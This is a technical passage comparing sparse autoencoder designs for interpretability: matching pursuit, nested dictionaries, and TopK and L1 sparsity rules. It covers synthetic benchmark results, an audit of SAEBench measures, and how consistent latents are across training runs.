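Matching pursuit is another approach to hierarchy, separate from both nested dictionaries and multi-k training. It leaves the reconstruction loss alone and changes the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around this algorithm, which dates from 1993. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
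2. Find the latent whose decoder direction fits the remainder best.
3. Set that latent's activation to the length of the remainder along its direction, and subtract what it writes.
4. Repeat with what is left, up to a chosen number of steps.

When features 1 and 2 of the pentagon are both present at strength 1, latents 1 and 2 fit equally well. If the algorithm picks latent 1 first, that latent gets an activation of 1.31. Subtracting its contribution also removes the part of feature 2 that overlaps with feature 1, so latent 2 then gets 0.90. The squared error is 0.09. A TopK encoder with the same directions and no offsets would give both latents 1.31, with a squared error of 0.25.

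Each extra step reduces the squared error by the square of the new activation, so the error never increases. Researchers can therefore change the number of active latents after training. TopK works badly under this change unless they train it at several values of k.

Costa and colleagues base their case for the method on how networks may arrange related concepts. Earlier work suggests that a parent concept's direction is perpendicular to its children's, while siblings' directions can overlap. Each step of matching pursuit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent it has just used, so it can detect "dog" first and then the breed from what is left.

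The test used 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When siblings overlapped only slightly, the child latents of L1 and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed their parents. Nested SAEs kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative similarities. Only matching pursuit reproduced both relationships, though it too did worse when siblings overlapped heavily.

Hedging could explain the negative similarities. Suppose the parent's latent also writes 0.1 of each of its three children. When one child is present, its latent has to add the missing 0.9 of that child and remove 0.1 of each sibling. The latents of any two siblings then have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, even if the true features are perpendicular.

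On four image models, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs at the same L0. On CLIP, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that fire only for images or only for captions, while matching pursuit SAEs learned many that fire for both. Costa and colleagues say they wanted a design whose assumptions fit hierarchical features, rather than a superior design, and they warn that it may suit other arrangements poorly.

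The SynthSAEBench results suggest that some of the extra explained variance comes from wrong latents that still reconstruct the input well. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both present, TopK wrongly picks latent 2, because their sum points along feature 2. Matching pursuit makes the same mistake, but it reconstructs the input perfectly with latent 2 alone, so the mistake doesn't show up in its reconstruction error.

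Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect on a large scale. They kept all the features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, so the features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for matching pursuit, even though matching pursuit's direction match and F1 fell. Matching pursuit's high explained variance on image models is therefore weak evidence that it found better features there.

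Other evidence is more favorable to matching pursuit, at least for images. When Choi and colleagues compared seven methods by classifying images from the five most informative latents, matching pursuit scored highest on both image models. But it scored lowest on both language models across 113 text classification tasks. They had trained it with at most 32 steps and then ran it until about 128 latents were active, which may have lowered its scores.

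### What the artificial data assumes

Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how common they are or how strongly they depend on one another, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

Some design choices in these tests probably help nested SAEs. Parent features are at least as common as their children and on average slightly stronger, so they should take the early places in a nested dictionary. Rare but very strong children could take those places instead, but they hardly ever occur. The shortest prefix has 128 latents, one for each tree, and the next two prefix sizes, 512 and 2,048, equal the number of features at the next two levels. Nobody could match the prefixes this well on a language model, where the number of features at each level is unknown.

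The reported variations change the depth of the trees but keep the hierarchy. So the benchmark shows that nesting works well when features have the kind of hierarchy its loss rewards. How often real features have that structure is still unknown.

### Testing the benchmarks

Chanin's May 2026 audit recommended dropping two of SAEBench's measures. It also tested the benchmarks on deliberately broken SAEs. One was a Gemma Scope SAE with its decoder directions shuffled, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Another had random weights but about the same L0.

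| SAE | Sparse probing, 113 datasets | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or automated interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. A random SAE also achieved most of the intact SAE's score on both, which leaves only a narrow range of scores for distinguishing good SAEs from each other.

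This limits what the earlier scores of nested SAEs can show. Their lead in sparse probing is evidence about the encoder, which absorption damages, but it doesn't measure whether hedging has mixed other features into the decoder directions.

Nested SAEs lead on spurious correlation removal (SCR) by too much for the gap to be noise. When Chanin repeated the test on one SAE with new random seeds and 20 latents deleted, the scores varied by only about 3%. But it is unclear what a high score means. Across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, the rank correlation between SCR and direction match was +0.65 with 10 latents deleted, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. SAEBench typically deletes 20, which is between the setting where higher scores went with better latents and those where they went with worse ones. Even with 10 deleted, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often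 or how strongly the features fired.

The direct comparison with known features is therefore better support for nesting than the SCR score ever was, despite the favorable choice of data.

Benchmarks also distinguish very different SAEs better than similar ones. For four SAEs that differed in design and L0, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. For four nested SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, the average was 0.08, so which one looked best depended largely on the measure.

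Even nested SAEs' lead in sparse probing may not hold across models. Choi and colleagues used the same 113 text tasks on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. When the probe used a single latent and L0 was about 128, nested SAEs scored 0.72 on Pythia and 0.74 on GPT-2, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.73 and 0.75. At an L0 of 64 on GPT-2, the two tied. SAEBench had found the advantage mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model.

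### One nested loss, three sparsity rules

Most comparisons change the sparsity rule or the loss, so they can't show whether L1 would do better with nested training. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence, although its subject is how to choose training images for classifiers. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues trained six SAEs with 16,384 latents on DINOv3, an image model, all using a nested loss with ten prefixes. The last column shows how much accuracy a classifier lost when given the reconstructions.

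| Sparsity rule | Average L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.60 | 39% | 51 points |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 150.7 | 0.22 | 17% | 6 points |
| TopK, k = 16 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 3% | 9 points |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32.0 | 0.26 | 3% | 6 points |
| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 1% | 9 points |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 32.1 | 0.26 | 1% | 6 points |

The L1 SAE with the weaker penalty damaged the classifier as little as TopK with k = 32 did, but it needed almost five times as many active latents. Nested training evidently didn't make up for L1's disadvantage. The choice between TopK and BatchTopK hardly affected reconstruction.

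The other differences in the table are harder to interpret. The L1 SAE with the stronger penalty had fewer than half as many active latents as any other, so it was bound to reconstruct badly. Only the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had an auxiliary loss, which could account for their lower share of dead latents. Zhang and colleagues also report no SAE trained without nesting and no measure of absorption, so the table can't show whether nesting narrowed the gap between the sparsity rules or fixed absorption, as it was designed to do.

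### Do separate runs find the same latents?

Consistency is one thing that researchers can measure on a real model without knowing its features. They train the same SAE several times with different random seeds, pair up latents with similar directions, and check how closely each pair agrees. In another paper from October 2026, Choi and colleagues did this on two image models and two language models, at three widths and three values of L0. They compared existing SAEs with their own sparse-coding method, which replaces the encoder with a search for each input. These are the averages over all four models:

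| Method | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations | Latents neither dead nor duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Nested | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Sparse coding | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

Nested SAEs had the least consistent directions across runs, scoring below BatchTopK on every model. On CLIP, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, their similarity between runs was only 0.27. Nesting seems to make SAEs less stable, possibly because different features take the early positions in different runs, and each short prefix then mixes in the features it lacks.

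Low consistency doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, since two runs could each find different true features if the model has more features than the SAE has latents. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between runs closely tracked how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90, but that data had no hierarchy. With hierarchical features, every run might absorb the same parents in the same way, so high consistency doesn't prove that the latents are right. Nearly identical latents can also inflate the score because they are easy to match, and this probably happens with matching pursuit.

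The sparse-coding method also provides a test of how shrinkage affects a dictionary. On Pythia-160M, when Choi and colleagues left out the step that refits the activations without the L1 penalty, 9,767 of 12,288 latents died and the method explained 69% of the variance. Adding the refitting step at a similar L0 left no dead latents and raised the explained variance to 92%. On CLIP, refitting raised the explained variance only from 87% to 92%, and no latents died either way.

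The search still uses an L1 penalty, so it still rewards absorption. The method also seems to split features more than ordinary SAEs do. On CLIP, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including latents for fur, tails and puppies. L1 and TopK SAEs kept a single broad latent. Choi and colleagues count the split as an advantage because the six latents respond to different parts of the picture. But someone who wants to find every golden retriever has to know about all six, which is a familiar problem with feature splitting.

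The search is also slow. With the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, it took about ten times as long as TopK to train and 22 times as long to run. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.
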